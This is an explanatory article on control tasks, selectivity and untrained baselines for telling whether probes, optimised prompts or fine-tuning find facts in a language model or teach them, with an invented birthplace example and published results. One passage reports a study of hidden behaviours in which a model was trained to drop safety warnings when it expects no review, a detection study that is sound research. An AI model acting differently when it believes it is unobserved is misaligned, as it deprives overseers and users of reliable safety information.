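# Control tasks and baselines for telling whether an elicitation procedure found or taught a fact

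## What is the difference between finding a fact in a model and teaching it?

A language model is a computer program that computes how likely each possible word is to come next in a text or to fill a gap in it. Developers train such programs on very large bodies of text, and a trained model completes many factual sentences correctly. For example, it may well rank "Florence" first after "Dante was born in". Researchers want to know how many such facts a given model holds. Plain questions give only a rough answer, because a model can hold a fact and still fail to produce it when the wording is unhelpful. So researchers have built elicitation procedures, which are methods found by training or search for getting an answer out of a model.

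When an elicitation procedure that learns from examples produces the right answer, the model may have held the fact already, or the procedure may have picked it up from the examples. *Factual Probing Is [MASK]* (Zhong, Friedman and Chen, 2021) calls the first possibility "learning to recall" and the second "learning". Researchers run extra experiments, called controls, to tell them apart.

### The model and the ways into it

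A language model is a neural network, which computes its output through layers of arithmetic operations. Training determines the values of its parameters, often billions of numbers, which then stay the same from one question to the next. Its activations are the intermediate results it computes for a particular input. The parameters store whatever the model retained from its training text. When the input includes the name "Dante", the activations may contain only some of what the parameters store about him.

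In most of this work, a fact is a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Dante, place of birth, Florence). The target model is the model whose knowledge is in question. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), a study of factual recall, uses two standards for whether a model holds a fact. A model encodes a fact if it can reproduce it in at least one context, for instance when given the original source text cut off just before the answer. It knows the fact only if it answers correctly however the question is worded, and in both directions (for example, from person to city and from city to person). Elicitation procedures are of interest mainly for facts that a model encodes but does not know.

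Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define the removal of a fact in terms of a model's parameters. They study unlearning, which is training meant to delete facts from a model. For example, unlearning has removed the fact of whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949 only if the resulting parameters would be the same, apart from chance variation, had the true answer been the other year. In symbols, with Y for the answer, θ for the original parameters and U for the unlearning process, the mutual information I(U(θ), Y) must be zero. Conversely, a fact can be called "stored" if the parameters depend on what the answer is. As Deeb and Roger point out, this works only for answers that nobody could guess from general knowledge, and some birthplaces can be guessed.

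One of four common ways to look for a fact in a model is to train a probe, a small supervised model that predicts some property from the target model's activations. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes running the target model on a set of inputs, recording its activations at some layer, and training a classifier to predict the property from them, all without changing the target model.

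An optimised prompt also leaves the model's parameters unchanged and alters only the input. Zhong and colleagues put a few free vectors around the subject's name, in place of the words of a question, and adjusted them step by step to make the right answers in a training set more probable. They tested this on BERT, a language model from Google, with a benchmark of about 34,000 facts. BERT got 31.1% of them right with hand-written prompts and 48.6% with optimised ones.

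Fine-tuning continues to train the target model, which changes the model's parameters. The last method gives the target model's activations to a second language model, which answers questions about them in natural language.

Whatever the procedure, researchers split their facts into a training set, which the procedure learns from, and a test set of held-out facts, which they use to score it. Zhong and colleagues used 800 training facts for each relation and 200 more for tuning the method, and none of these facts appeared in the benchmark.

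### A thousand birthplaces

An invented example will help to keep the possibilities apart. None of its numbers comes from a real experiment.

Suppose 1,000 people were each born in one of ten cities, with 20% born in the most common one. A researcher feeds their names into a target model one at a time and records the activations. She trains a probe on the activations and true cities of 800 people, then uses it to predict the cities of the other 200 from their activations. The probe is right for 124 of them, or 62%.

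Always naming the largest city would have been right for about 40 people, and the probe did better than that. This doesn't by itself show that the target model stores any of these people's birthplaces, because the target model never had to produce a birthplace in this experiment. It supplied activations, and the probe, a separate piece of software trained on 800 correct answers, used them to predict the birthplaces.

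### Why a high score does not settle the matter

Hewitt and Liang (2019) argue in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if activations preserve the whole input, a sufficiently expressive probe with enough training data can learn any task from them. Such a probe can identify the name in the input and learn to attach whatever answer the training data contain, true or false. In that case, the target model has contributed only the spelling of the name. Hewitt and Liang suggest thinking of probes as craftspeople, whose results depend on their own abilities as well as on their materials.

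Their experiments covered only grammar and only probes, but the same worry applies to facts and to other elicitation procedures. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, also warns that high probe accuracy may reflect the capacity of the classifier.

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that, before fine-tuning, a capability a model has but does not show can look identical to one it lacks. Both then improve with more training data, so one would expect an accuracy curve that climbs from zero to ninety per cent in either case. They add that the distinction matters outside the field because people with little data and computing power may be able to bring out a dangerous capability that is already latent in a model. If somebody would have to teach the capability,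 the barrier is higher and easier to predict.

*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that the type of training does not determine whether it brings out what is already in the model or adds something new. Fine-tuning on good enough demonstrations can teach behaviour that the model would not have produced by itself, while reinforcement learning (training by reward), which has a reputation for discovering new behaviour, may only amplify what the model could already do.

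### Four places an answer can come from

An elicitation procedure's correct answer can come from a fact stored in the target model, from the same fact in the procedure's training data, from patterns across other facts in that data, or from knowledge already built into the procedure. The procedure has found the fact in the target model only if the answer came from the first of these sources.

The easiest rival explanation to understand is that the same fact was in the training data. If the researcher had scored her probe on the 800 people it trained on, a high score would have shown very little, since the probe could have memorised the answers. The standard remedy is to test on held-out facts. This works as long as the training and test sets share no facts, but they often overlap in ways that are easy to miss. Deeb and Roger found that several questions in an existing set about hazardous knowledge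 drew on the same information, so they had to filter the set before splitting it. In the birthplace example, entering one person under two spellings would cause the same problem.

Regularities are harder to deal with, because a clean split does not remove them. Zhong and colleagues found that some facts can be predicted from other facts of the same relation. A very simple statistical classifier, trained on the facts without a language model, learned that a subject with "football" in its name is probably a member of FIFA. It also learned that BMW makes the BMW M Coupe. Earlier work on factual knowledge had commonly assumed that such prediction was impossible, so that learning Dante was born in Florence would not help predict John Donne's birthplace. For people, the clues are in their names. If most of the Rossis among the 800 come from one city, guessing that city for a held-out Rossi is reasonable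 and requires no stored fact about him.

Deeb and Roger fine-tune a model on some facts and test it on others. They write that this method is reliable only if training on the first set would not raise accuracy on the second for a model that had seen neither. They made up a dataset of random names with random birth years so that they could be confident of this in one case.

An elicitation procedure can also bring in knowledge of its own. A small probe starts with random parameters, so it brings in almost none, but a second language model brings in a great deal. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested for this by inventing people with countries of origin and favourite foods. They trained the second model on these people, while the target model learned nothing about them. They then passed the target model's activations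 to the second model and asked about the people. If the second model had reported only what the target model knew, it would have scored zero. One method of reading the activations got 12% of the countries and 45% of the foods right, and another got 24% and 38%. Some of the correct answers could be lucky guesses, since the second model's training data had at most ten possible answers for each attribute. But even a lucky guess from that list would depend on what the second model had learned in training, not on anything the target model knew.

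The four sources can mix. For example, a model may have no record of where a particular Rossi was born but have learned in its original training that Italian-sounding names tend to go with Italian cities. Its activations for the name could then encode "probably Italian" without encoding the birthplace. Zhong and colleagues list this possibility and say that their analysis cannot show which route led to any single prediction. In that case the knowledge does belong to the target model, but it is knowledge about names rather than about where this person was born.

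### How a control works

Belinkov argues that a probe's score, such as 87.8 in his example, can't be called high or low without a comparison. The score depends on the probe, the target model, the data used to train the target model, and the data used to train and test the probe. A control experiment changes one of these factors and keeps the rest the same. If the score stays the same, that factor was not responsible for it, and if the score drops, the size of the drop gives some idea of how much the factor contributed.

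The main controls differ in what they change. A control task keeps the inputs and the possible answers but assigns answers to inputs at random. An untrained baseline keeps the target model's architecture but gives it random parameters. A guessing baseline uses the question and the procedure's training data, but none of the target model's knowledge. A never-exposed model is as similar to the target model as possible, but was trained on data that lacked the fact.

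| Control | Ingredient changed | Source ruled out if the control scores low |
|---|---|---|
| Control task | The answers in the procedure's data, now random | The same fact in the training data, memorised by the procedure |
| Untrained baseline | The target model's parameters, now random | Memorised facts and regularities that need no trained model |
| Guessing baseline | Access to the target model's knowledge, now absent | Regularities that the chosen predictor can exploit |
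| Never-exposed model | The target model's exposure to the fact | All the rivals to the stored fact, including knowledge the procedure brings |

A low score on a control rules a source out only if the control had a fair chance of detecting it. If a crude guessing baseline misses a pattern in the surnames, the probe may still have used it.

Keeping the rest the same is hard in practice. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) apply the same logic to hidden behaviours rather than facts. They fine-tune a small fraction of a model's parameters on examples of a behaviour, expecting a model that already has the behaviour to pick it up more quickly. But any model might quickly pick up a behaviour that is easy to learn, so they repeat the run on control models, which they believe lack the behaviour, and on control datasets,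 which contain other behaviours.

In the study's tightest comparison, both models start from the same 8-billion-parameter model. One has learned, for example, to leave out warnings about obvious dangers when its instructions suggest that nobody will review the answer, while its twin has learned always to give them. For all five behaviours tested, the model with the hidden behaviour showed more of it than its twin after 5% of the parameters were fine-tuned. It is reasonable to credit this difference to the hidden behaviour. The study later compares Gemma, a Google model that tends to express distress in long conversations, with two models from other developers that do not. Gemma takes up the behaviour when fewer parameters are fine-tuned than the other two need. But the three models also differ in training data, design and much else, so this comparison is weaker evidence, though it still has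 some value.

Some controls compare how many examples or training steps models need to get the answers right, instead of comparing their accuracy. They test whether a model that already had the fact needs fewer than one that didn't.

The researcher with the 1,000 people needs more experiments to interpret her 62%. The target model could store well over half of the birthplaces, or it could store none and the probe could have learned to guess birthplaces from surnames, or the result could come from some mixture of the two. She needs to test how well the same probe can learn cities drawn at random, how it scores on the activations of an untrained network, how well the names alone predict the birthplaces, and what happens with a model that wasn't trained on text about these people.

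## What does a control task measure, and what does selectivity show?

The researcher with the 1,000 birthplaces needed to know how well her probe could learn cities drawn at random. Hewitt and Liang devised this kind of test, called a control task, in 2019. They designed it for grammar, where the same words recur in different sentences. In a list of birthplaces, each person usually appears only once, which changes what the test can show.

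### Random tags for words

Hewitt and Liang ran ELMo, a language model from 2018, on English sentences from the Penn Treebank, a collection in which linguists have marked the grammar of every sentence. They trained a probe to predict each word's tag from ELMo's first-layer activations for that word. The tag is one of 45 parts of speech, such as noun, verb or adverb.

To make the control task, they drew one of the 45 tags at random for each word in the vocabulary, with probability proportional to the tag's real frequency. Each word kept its random tag in every sentence, so if "table" drew "adverb", it counted as an adverb everywhere. They then trained the same kind of probe on the same activations to predict the random tags, and tested it on new sentences.

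ELMo can't have learned these tags, because Hewitt and Liang made them up. To get one right other than by luck, the probe has to identify the word from the activations and reproduce the tag that the word had in the training sentences. Selectivity compares this with the real task:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A control task can measure memorisation only if words recur. If "table" occurs in both the training and the test sentences, a probe that memorised its tag can give the same tag again. If a test word never occurred in training, the probe can only guess. The highest possible control score is therefore the share of test words that also occurred in training, plus the share guessed correctly among the rest. Hewitt and Liang contrast control tasks with earlier experiments that gave each example its own random label, which left no pattern to carry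 over to new data.

They also built a control for a harder task, finding the word that a given word depends on grammatically (in "red table", "red" depends on "table"). For the control, they randomly gave each word one of three rules: always attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last.

### Accurate probes that also memorise

A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activations for each possible tag and picks the tag with the highest sum. A probe with a hidden layer first computes intermediate values, called units, which let it learn more complicated rules. The table gives some of Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech results as percentages. A rank of 10 means the linear probe can use only ten combinations of the activations.

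| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| The same with dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The probe with a large hidden layer beats the linear probe by a tenth of a point on the real tags and by more than 21 points on the random tags. Hewitt and Liang suggest that its small advantage on the real tags may come from its greater ability to fit labels rather than from extra information in ELMo's representations.

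The harder grammatical task gave lower selectivities. The probe with one hidden layer got 92.3% on the real task and 93.0% on the control, a selectivity of −0.7, so the random rules were slightly easier for it than English grammar. A simpler probe, similar to the linear one but applied to pairs of words, had a selectivity of 6.6 but got only 89.0% on the real task. Hewitt and Liang accept that a researcher might prefer the less selective probe here, since the simpler one seems unable to extract some information about sentence structure.

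They then tried several standard ways of restraining a probe. Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6 and lowered real accuracy by only a tenth of a point. Using fewer training sentences also helped with parts of speech, because the real tags take fewer examples to learn than the random ones, but it lowered real accuracy considerably on the harder task. Weight decay, which penalises large parameters, worked when the penalty was the right size. Dropout, which sets a random portion of the values to zero during training, was the most popular method at the time. It didn't reliably help probes with hidden layers, but it did help the simple ones, raising the linear probe's selectivity from 26.0 to 29.8.

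The linear probe's control score of 71.2% gives an idea of how far a probe of this kind could get by recognising words and attaching labels to them. It doesn't justify splitting the 97.2% scored on the real tags into 71.2 points of memorising and 26 points of reading ELMo's knowledge. The two scores come from separately trained probes, and the one that learned the real tags may have memorised very little.

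That score also depends on the activations. Earlier studies had found that probes on ELMo's first layer predict parts of speech slightly better than probes on its second, and Hewitt and Liang found the same with their linear probe, which scored 97.2% on the first layer and 96.6% on the second. But its selectivity was higher on the second layer, at 31.4 against 26.0. This reversal comes entirely from the control, where the same probe scored 71.2% on the first layer and 65.2% on the second. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer is closer to the raw words, so a probe can identify each word from it more easily and may use the word's identity to predict the real tags. They offer this as an alternative to the view that the first layer represents grammar better, and their numbers don't rule out either explanation.

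### From words to birthplaces

Suppose the researcher now gives each of her 1,000 people a random city, in proportion to the real frequencies. She trains the same probe on the random cities of 800 people and tests it on the other 200. A held-out person's random city is unrelated to anything in the training set, so the probe can do no better than name the most common city every time, which is right for about 20% of people. The probe got 62% on the real cities, so its selectivity is 42 points.

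That is higher than any selectivity in the table above, but it is very weak evidence, because every probe would score about 20% or less on this control, whether it could memorise 800 arbitrary cities or none. Her probe might be an extremely good memoriser that reproduces the random cities of 95% of the people it trained on, and its selectivity would still be 42 points.

Memorising can even raise selectivity. A probe that has closely fitted the random cities will spread its answers for new people over all ten cities, roughly as often as each occurred in training, instead of always naming the most common one. If the other nine cities are equally common, these answers match a held-out person's random city about 11% of the time (0.2² + 9 × 0.089²). Selectivity then rises to 51 points, although Hewitt and Liang designed it to fall when a probe memorises more.

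*Tokenization and Architecture Jointly Allocate Component Roles in Time Series Transformers* (2026), a study of networks that forecast numerical series, uses a control with labels drawn afresh for every item. It notes that accuracy on such a control stays at chance by construction, so the control does not measure what the probe could memorise. The study instead restricts the probe to a linear form.

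Other recent work draws stronger conclusions from the same kind of control. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) trains probes on thirteen language models to sort the state of the evidence available to the model into three classes. The probes get between 69% and 91% right. With shuffled labels they average 33%, and every model, from 90 million to 32 billion parameters, is within about a point of that. The study concludes that the probe isn't simply separating arbitrary classes. But if the scores are for new examples, as is usual, a probe could separate arbitrary classes perfectly in training and still get 33%. *Understanding AI from the Inside* also describes a control task as random labels assigned to inputs, and takes high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the property. It doesn't mention that each word in the original task keeps the same random label wherever it appears, which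 is what made the task informative.

*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) makes the more modest claim that shuffled labels check the link between labels and activations, and it adds a separate test that uses only the text. Such a control is still worth running because it can expose mistakes. If the researcher had accidentally put the same rows in her training and test sets, the random cities would carry over and the control score would rise well above 20%. The control wouldn't expose one person entered under two spellings, though, because she would have drawn a separate random city for each spelling.

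The 200 test people are new to the probe, so it can't have memorised their answers, but it may still rely on regularities it learned in training, since a held-out Rossi has a familiar surname. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how language models count the letters in words, tests its linear probe only on words that were not in the training set. It argues that the probe can't have memorised their letter counts, so control tasks do not apply and the results reflect what the activations contain. This is right about memorised answers but less convincing about regularities, since new words may still be built from familiar pieces.

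Testing on held-out items does expose plain memorising, which was common in *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026). The study trained probes with 1,024 hidden units on tasks that included matching countries with their capitals. On the training set, 591 probes ranked the right answer in their top ten at least 95% of the time. On the test set, only 165 of these did so at least half the time, and the other 426 did so less than 10% of the time. The study describes this as the asymmetry that control tasks were meant to detect, though here comparing the training and test scores is enough to detect it.

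### Objections to random labels

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, agree that probing needs baselines but criticise the way Hewitt and Liang made theirs. The control task gives each word one fixed tag, whereas in English a word like "love" can be a noun in one sentence and a verb in another. The best possible solution to the control task is therefore a look-up table with no learned parameters. It returns the tag the word had in training, or the most frequent tag if the word is new. Pimentel and colleagues think the control task is too unlike language to serve as a comparison.

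In Hewitt and Liang's defence, testing whether a probe can act as a look-up table requires a task that only a look-up table can solve. The objection is stronger against the subtraction, because the real task and the control differ in ambiguity as well as in whether the labels mean anything. The problem nearly disappears for birthplaces. A person has the same birthplace in every sentence, so assigning each person a random city creates a control with the same form as the real task.

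Pimentel and colleagues also ask why a good probe should be bad at memorising, when memorising is a large part of knowing a language. For facts, it matters whether the target model or the probe did the memorising, though their question sounds even more apt here because a stored birthplace is a memorised one. A probe too small to hold 800 cities can't have supplied them, which is a reason to prefer a small probe. But the target model may store a fact in a form that a small probe can't read, so a researcher who chooses her probe by selectivity alone could miss facts that are there.

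The two sides also disagree about how to interpret one kind of error. Hewitt and Liang found that probes with a hidden layer often mistook company names such as "Environmental Systems Co." for plurals, apparently because of the final "s" in "Systems", while linear probes did so much less. They suspected that the more powerful probe was combining clues that are separate in ELMo's representations, and so reflected those representations less faithfully. Pimentel and colleagues reply that the powerful probe makes fewer errors overall, and that anyone worried about misreading a model should use the most accurate probe available.

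The more basic disagreement is that Pimentel and colleagues treat probing as a way to estimate mutual information, the amount, in bits, by which knowing the activations reduces uncertainty about the label. Apart from sampling error, a probe's estimate never exceeds the true amount, and a better probe gets closer to it. On this view, "the activations encode the property" and "the probe learned the task" mean the same thing, so Hewitt and Liang posed a false choice.

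Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defend the choice with the same mathematics. Write T for the true label and R for the activations. The probe's loss, measured as cross-entropy (a penalty for giving the right label a low probability), breaks up as follows:

loss = H(T) − I(T;R) + KL

H(T) is the uncertainty about the label before anyone looks at the activations, I(T;R) is the mutual information between the label and the activations, and KL is the extra loss from an imperfect probe. Suppose H(T) is 3 bits. The loss is 1.2 bits if the activations carry 2.5 bits about the label and the probe's KL is 0.7, but it is also 1.2 if they carry only 2 bits and the KL is 0.2. A researcher therefore can't tell from a low loss alone whether the activations carry a lot of information about the label or the probe has learned the task well.

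Zhu and Rudzicz then subtract the real task's loss from the control task's loss. If the control labels are independent of the activations and the probe is about equally imperfect on both tasks, the KL terms cancel and the difference tracks I(T;R), up to a constant. This argument works well for labels drawn afresh for each example, but less well for Hewitt and Liang's tags, which are random but fixed for each word. The word determines the tag, and the word is fairly easy to identify from the activations. The activations therefore carry information about the tags, and the subtraction doesn't remove it.

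Zhu and Rudzicz also argue that control tasks are nearly equivalent to control functions, an alternative from Pimentel and colleagues that alters the activations instead of the labels. Belinkov repeats this, saying it holds in theory and in practice. The practical evidence is weak, because over more than 10,000 probe settings, the rank correlations between the control-task and control-function criteria were only 0.16, 0.09 and 0.14 for English, French and Spanish. Zhu and Rudzicz call this high agreement because correlations were just as low when they switched between accuracy and cross-entropy within one criterion.

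Mutual information can't show whether a model stores a fact. Pimentel and colleagues themselves argue that if a model gives different activations to different sentences, its activations contain exactly as much information as the sentences do. A full name usually picks out one person, who has one birthplace, so in this sense the name alone already carries all the information about the birthplace. So do the activations of any network that keeps names apart, even an untrained one. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should try to measure how easily a probe can extract a property. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, took a step in this direction by reusing Hewitt and Liang's control tasks and counting the bits needed to transmit the labels.

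### A prompt that learned random tags

Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) report the most awkward result for selectivity in *Probing via Prompting*. To avoid the problem of the powerful probe, they replaced the separate classifier with a prefix of 200 trainable vectors in front of each sentence, and had GPT-2, a language model from OpenAI, name the tag itself. Training changed only the prefix. They compared this method with a linear probe and a probe with a hidden layer, using both real tags and random tags, with one random tag per word. The last column of the table is for a copy of GPT-2 with random parameters.

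| Procedure | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity | Random tags, untrained GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix | 94.3 | 74.5 | 19.8 | 7.7 |
| Hidden-layer probe | 94.0 | 69.6 | 24.4 | 45.7 |
| Linear probe | 89.6 | 48.8 | 40.8 | 35.8 |

The prefix has the worst selectivity of the three procedures. This surprised Li and colleagues, because another of their tests had suggested that the prefix could learn almost nothing by itself. In that test, they trained each procedure to predict the real tags from the untrained copy of GPT-2. The prefix scored 13.1%, barely above the 12.6% it would have scored by always choosing the most common tag, while the linear probe scored 38.8% and the hidden-layer probe 47.9%.

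To explain the conflict, they questioned the assumption that a model can't help a probe learn random tags, which would make the control score a measure of the probe alone. A pretrained model evidently does help a procedure learn meaningless labels. If it didn't, a procedure should learn the random tags about equally well from any activations. The last column shows that all three procedures learned fewer random tags from the untrained copy, and the prefix's score fell from 74.5% to 7.7%.

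The reason it helps is less certain. A probe has to identify a word before it can tag it, and training may put the word's identity into a form that is easier to use. Li and colleagues suggest that the prefix's vectors interact with every layer of the network and can steer a trained model towards a new task, whereas in a random network the noise interferes. They say this needs further study.

Their result changes what a high control score means, but it doesn't rule out that the prefix taught GPT-2 the real labels. No part of GPT-2 contained the random tags, so apart from lucky guesses, every correct one came from the training data. GPT-2 with a trained prefix learned arbitrary labels and reproduced them for three quarters of the words in new sentences, so it could presumably have learned real labels the same way. The prefix's poor performance on the untrained copy is only mildly reassuring,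 because a method that can't do anything with a random network can't memorise anything with one either.

### Shuffling only part of the pattern

Belinkov says that control tasks suit properties of single words, and that it is less clear how to apply them to whole sentences. Researchers studying other properties have had to decide for themselves what to randomise, and the usefulness of the control depends heavily on that choice.

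Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021), in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, is close to the birthplace example because it deals with facts. They trained probes to predict the coordinates and populations of some 3,500 cities and about 250 countries and territories from the activations for their names, and to predict whether two countries share a border. For the control they shuffled the right answers among the examples, trained the probe again, and averaged over ten such runs. For coordinates and populations they replaced selectivity with an error reduction:

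error reduction = 1 − error on the real task / error on the control task

A hidden-layer probe on BERT had an error reduction of 0.479 for city coordinates, meaning that its average error was about 48% lower than with shuffled coordinates. Its predictions were still off by thousands of kilometres. On borders, the probes were right 81% to 87% of the time, while the control was right 49% to 52% of the time, which is about chance.

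The control accuracy for borders is always near 50%, so subtracting it only adds noise. BERT has a higher accuracy than Word2Vec, an older method that assigns each word one fixed list of numbers (85.6% versus 84.9%). Word2Vec has the higher selectivity (0.36 versus 0.34), but only because its control accuracy happened to be 49% and BERT's 51%.

The shuffling may also have removed too much. If Liétard and colleagues split their data by pairs of countries, as their description suggests, most countries appeared in both the training and test sets. A probe could then have learned that China, for instance, has many neighbours, and guessed "yes" for new pairs that include it. Shuffling the answers across all pairs destroys this pattern too, so the control can't show how much of the 81% to 87% came from it.

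A better control keeps the pattern that a probe might exploit and randomises the rest. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, apply this to word statistics. If the property belongs to a pair of neighbouring words, they assign one random value to each pair instead of each word, and if it belongs to three words in a row, they assign one to each triple. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), labels change step by step along a sequence, and the control shuffles whole series of labels between sequences, keeping the order within each series. A probe can still predict as much from position alone as it could before the shuffling. On one of the paper's tasks, position alone gives 24.2%, the control probes average between 24.2% and 24.3%, and the real probes reach 100%.

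The fullest example is *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (Mehrafarin and Konstas, 2026). A chain of thought is the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Mehrafarin and Konstas copied the activations at each position in the chain, one position at a time, into a second run where the model had to answer the same question immediately. Only some of the copied activations made the model give the right answer. They then trained linear probes to predict, from the activations alone, which ones would do so.

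They scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5. Over 25 reasoning tasks, the average was 0.836 for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and 0.796 for Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B. The test questions were all new to the probes, so memorising whole questions could not explain these scores. But success is more common at earlier positions in a chain than at later ones, so a probe might have detected only the position and predicted the success rate there.

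Mehrafarin and Konstas used two controls against this. The first gave each position one random label for all questions. Positions recur across questions just as words recur across sentences, so a probe can learn these labels and use them on new questions. For Llama, the control probes reached 0.615, well above chance, which shows that the activations contain information about the position. The second control shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position. Each position kept its true success rate, but which questions succeeded there became random. These control probes reached 0.552, so knowing each position's success rate helps only a little.

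Subtracting this from the real score gives a mean within-position selectivity of 0.284 for Llama and 0.263 for Qwen. Selectivity was positive for all 50 probes, though only 0.042 for the weakest. Unlike the 42 points in the birthplace example, these results rule out a particular shortcut, because the control kept that shortcut available. Mehrafarin and Konstas dropped the control with one random label per position when they tested probes on a different task from the one they had trained them on. One task's random labels have no connection with another's, so that control would have been uninformative, just as random cities are for people who were not in the probe's training data.

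The researcher can copy both designs, using surnames instead of positions. First, she could give everyone with the same surname the same randomly chosen city. A held-out Rossi then has the same city as the Rossis in the training set, so the score measures how well the probe can recognise surnames and attach cities to them. Second, she could shuffle the true cities among people who share a surname, separately in the training and test sets. If most Rossis come from one city, this stays true in the control, and only the link between each Rossi and their own birthplace is lost.

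Suppose the probe gets 50% on the cities shuffled within surnames. Selectivity against this control is then 12 points instead of 42, and surnames alone would be unlikely to explain those 12 points. They could still come from first names, which the shuffling ignored. The true figure could also be somewhat higher than 12, because anyone with a unique surname keeps their true city in the shuffled data, which can inflate the control score.

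## What does an untrained model score on the same test?

Unlike the controls in the last section, which changed the labels, an untrained baseline changes the network. The researcher keeps the true birthplaces, the same split of names and the same kind of probe, but replaces the target model with a network that has the same architecture (the same layers, sizes and connections) and random parameters. Suppose the new probe gets 24% of the held-out birthplaces right, compared with 62% for the probe on the target model.

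Always naming the largest city would have scored 20%, so the untrained network hardly helped her probe. The untrained network's score is lower than many published experiments would suggest. Untrained networks often do much better than chance, and some have done as well as trained ones.

### Why random layers are useful to a probe

A language model first turns each word, or piece of a word, into a list of numbers, or vector, called an embedding. In an untrained network these numbers are random but stay the same every time a word appears, so "Rossi" always enters the network as the same arbitrary vector. The layers above mix and transform the vectors in a fixed way, and two different inputs almost never come out identical. A probe can therefore learn that a certain vector tends to go with Florence, just as someone can learn that number plates starting with a certain code come from a certain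 town without knowing what the code stands for.

In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) trained probes to tag parts of speech using an untrained model. A probe on the random embeddings alone got 90.2% of tags right. Giving each word its most frequent tag in the training data scores 89.9%, so the probe had evidently learned little more than a look-up table. A probe on the first random layer, which mixes in information about the surrounding words, scored 93.7%.

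### Two early studies of sentences

In *What you can cram into a single $&!#\* vector*, Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018) tested encoders, which are networks that compress a sentence into one vector, by training probes on 100,000 sentences for each of ten tasks. Their untrained encoders had random parameters but received word vectors that fastText had already learned from large amounts of text. The table gives accuracies in per cent for one architecture, a recurrent network that reads each sentence in both directions. The first column is for a plain average of the fastText vectors, with no encoder, and the last is for the recurrent network after training on English-to-French translation.

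| Task | Averaged word vectors | Untrained encoder | Trained encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of 1,000 words is in the sentence? | 91.6 | 88.8 | 58.3 |
| Is the main verb in the past or present? | 89.1 | 89.2 | 89.5 |
| How deep is the sentence's grammatical tree? | 37.1 | 46.2 | 51.7 |
| Has someone swapped two neighbouring words? | 50.8 | 70.6 | 73.7 |
| Has someone replaced a word with an odd one? | 54.2 | 73.3 | 73.2 |

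The other two columns show that word vectors are enough to identify tense, so the trained encoder's score of nearly 40 points above chance doesn't show that translation teaches a network about tense. Most verbs in a sentence share a tense, so it can be read from the average of the word vectors. In the last row, averaged vectors score barely above the 50% expected by chance at spotting the odd word, while the random encoder gets 73.3% and training adds nothing. Conneau and colleagues note that random recurrent layers mark the positions of words, but position shouldn't help here because the odd word can be anywhere. They attribute the result to some other bias of the architecture, which they don't explain.

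The untrained score depends on the architecture. On the first task, an untrained convolutional encoder, which processes words in small overlapping windows, scored 17.1%, while the untrained recurrent encoder scored 88.8%. An untrained score from one kind of network therefore can't serve as the baseline for another.

Zhang and Bowman's untrained networks used no pretrained word vectors, so all their weights were random. They also varied the amount of training data for the probe. The table compares the first layer of an untrained network with the better layer of a language model trained on 63 million sentences.

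| Share of the probe's training sentences | Untrained network | Language model | Gap | Each word's most frequent tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 93.7 | 96.9 | 3.2 | 89.9 |
| 10% | 90.5 | 96.1 | 5.6 | 88.6 |
| 1% | 74.5 | 94.8 | 20.3 | 81.8 |

With all the data, the untrained network beat some trained ones, including every network trained only to reproduce its input. It fell below the look-up table with 1% of the data. On a harder task with 1,327 grammatical categories, its gap to the language model also grew as the data shrank, from 7.7 points to 23.0.

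Zhang and Bowman suspected that, given enough examples, the probe identified the neighbouring words from the random activations and memorised which combinations went with which tags. To check, they trained probes to name the word a few places away from a given word. Probes did better at this on the untrained networks than on any of the trained ones. Since the trained networks preserved the words less well but predicted tags better, Zhang and Bowman concluded that training had taught these networks something about grammar beyond the identity of the words.

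I think this conclusion is fair, and it means the 3.2-point gap is a poor measure of what the language model learned.

The untrained network scored 93.7% by a method that the trained network may hardly use, so the difference between their scores doesn't measure how much training contributed.

The same applies to the researcher's 24%. She has only 800 names, and most of the surnames are probably rare. With 100,000 names, her probe would train on many more Rossis, and the untrained score would probably rise even though neither network had changed.

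### A board game that the network never saw

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) used an untrained model as a baseline to defend a powerful probe. They trained a small language model on transcripts of Othello, a game in which two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares and flip each other's discs. The transcripts contained only lists of moves, such as "C5", and the model learned to continue them with legal ones. The probes then predicted from the model's activations whether each square was empty, black or white. The table gives each probe's lowest error rate across all layers, in per cent. Always answering "empty" gives an error rate of 47%.

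| Probe | Untrained network | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7 | 20.4 |
| One hidden layer | 25.4 | 1.7 |

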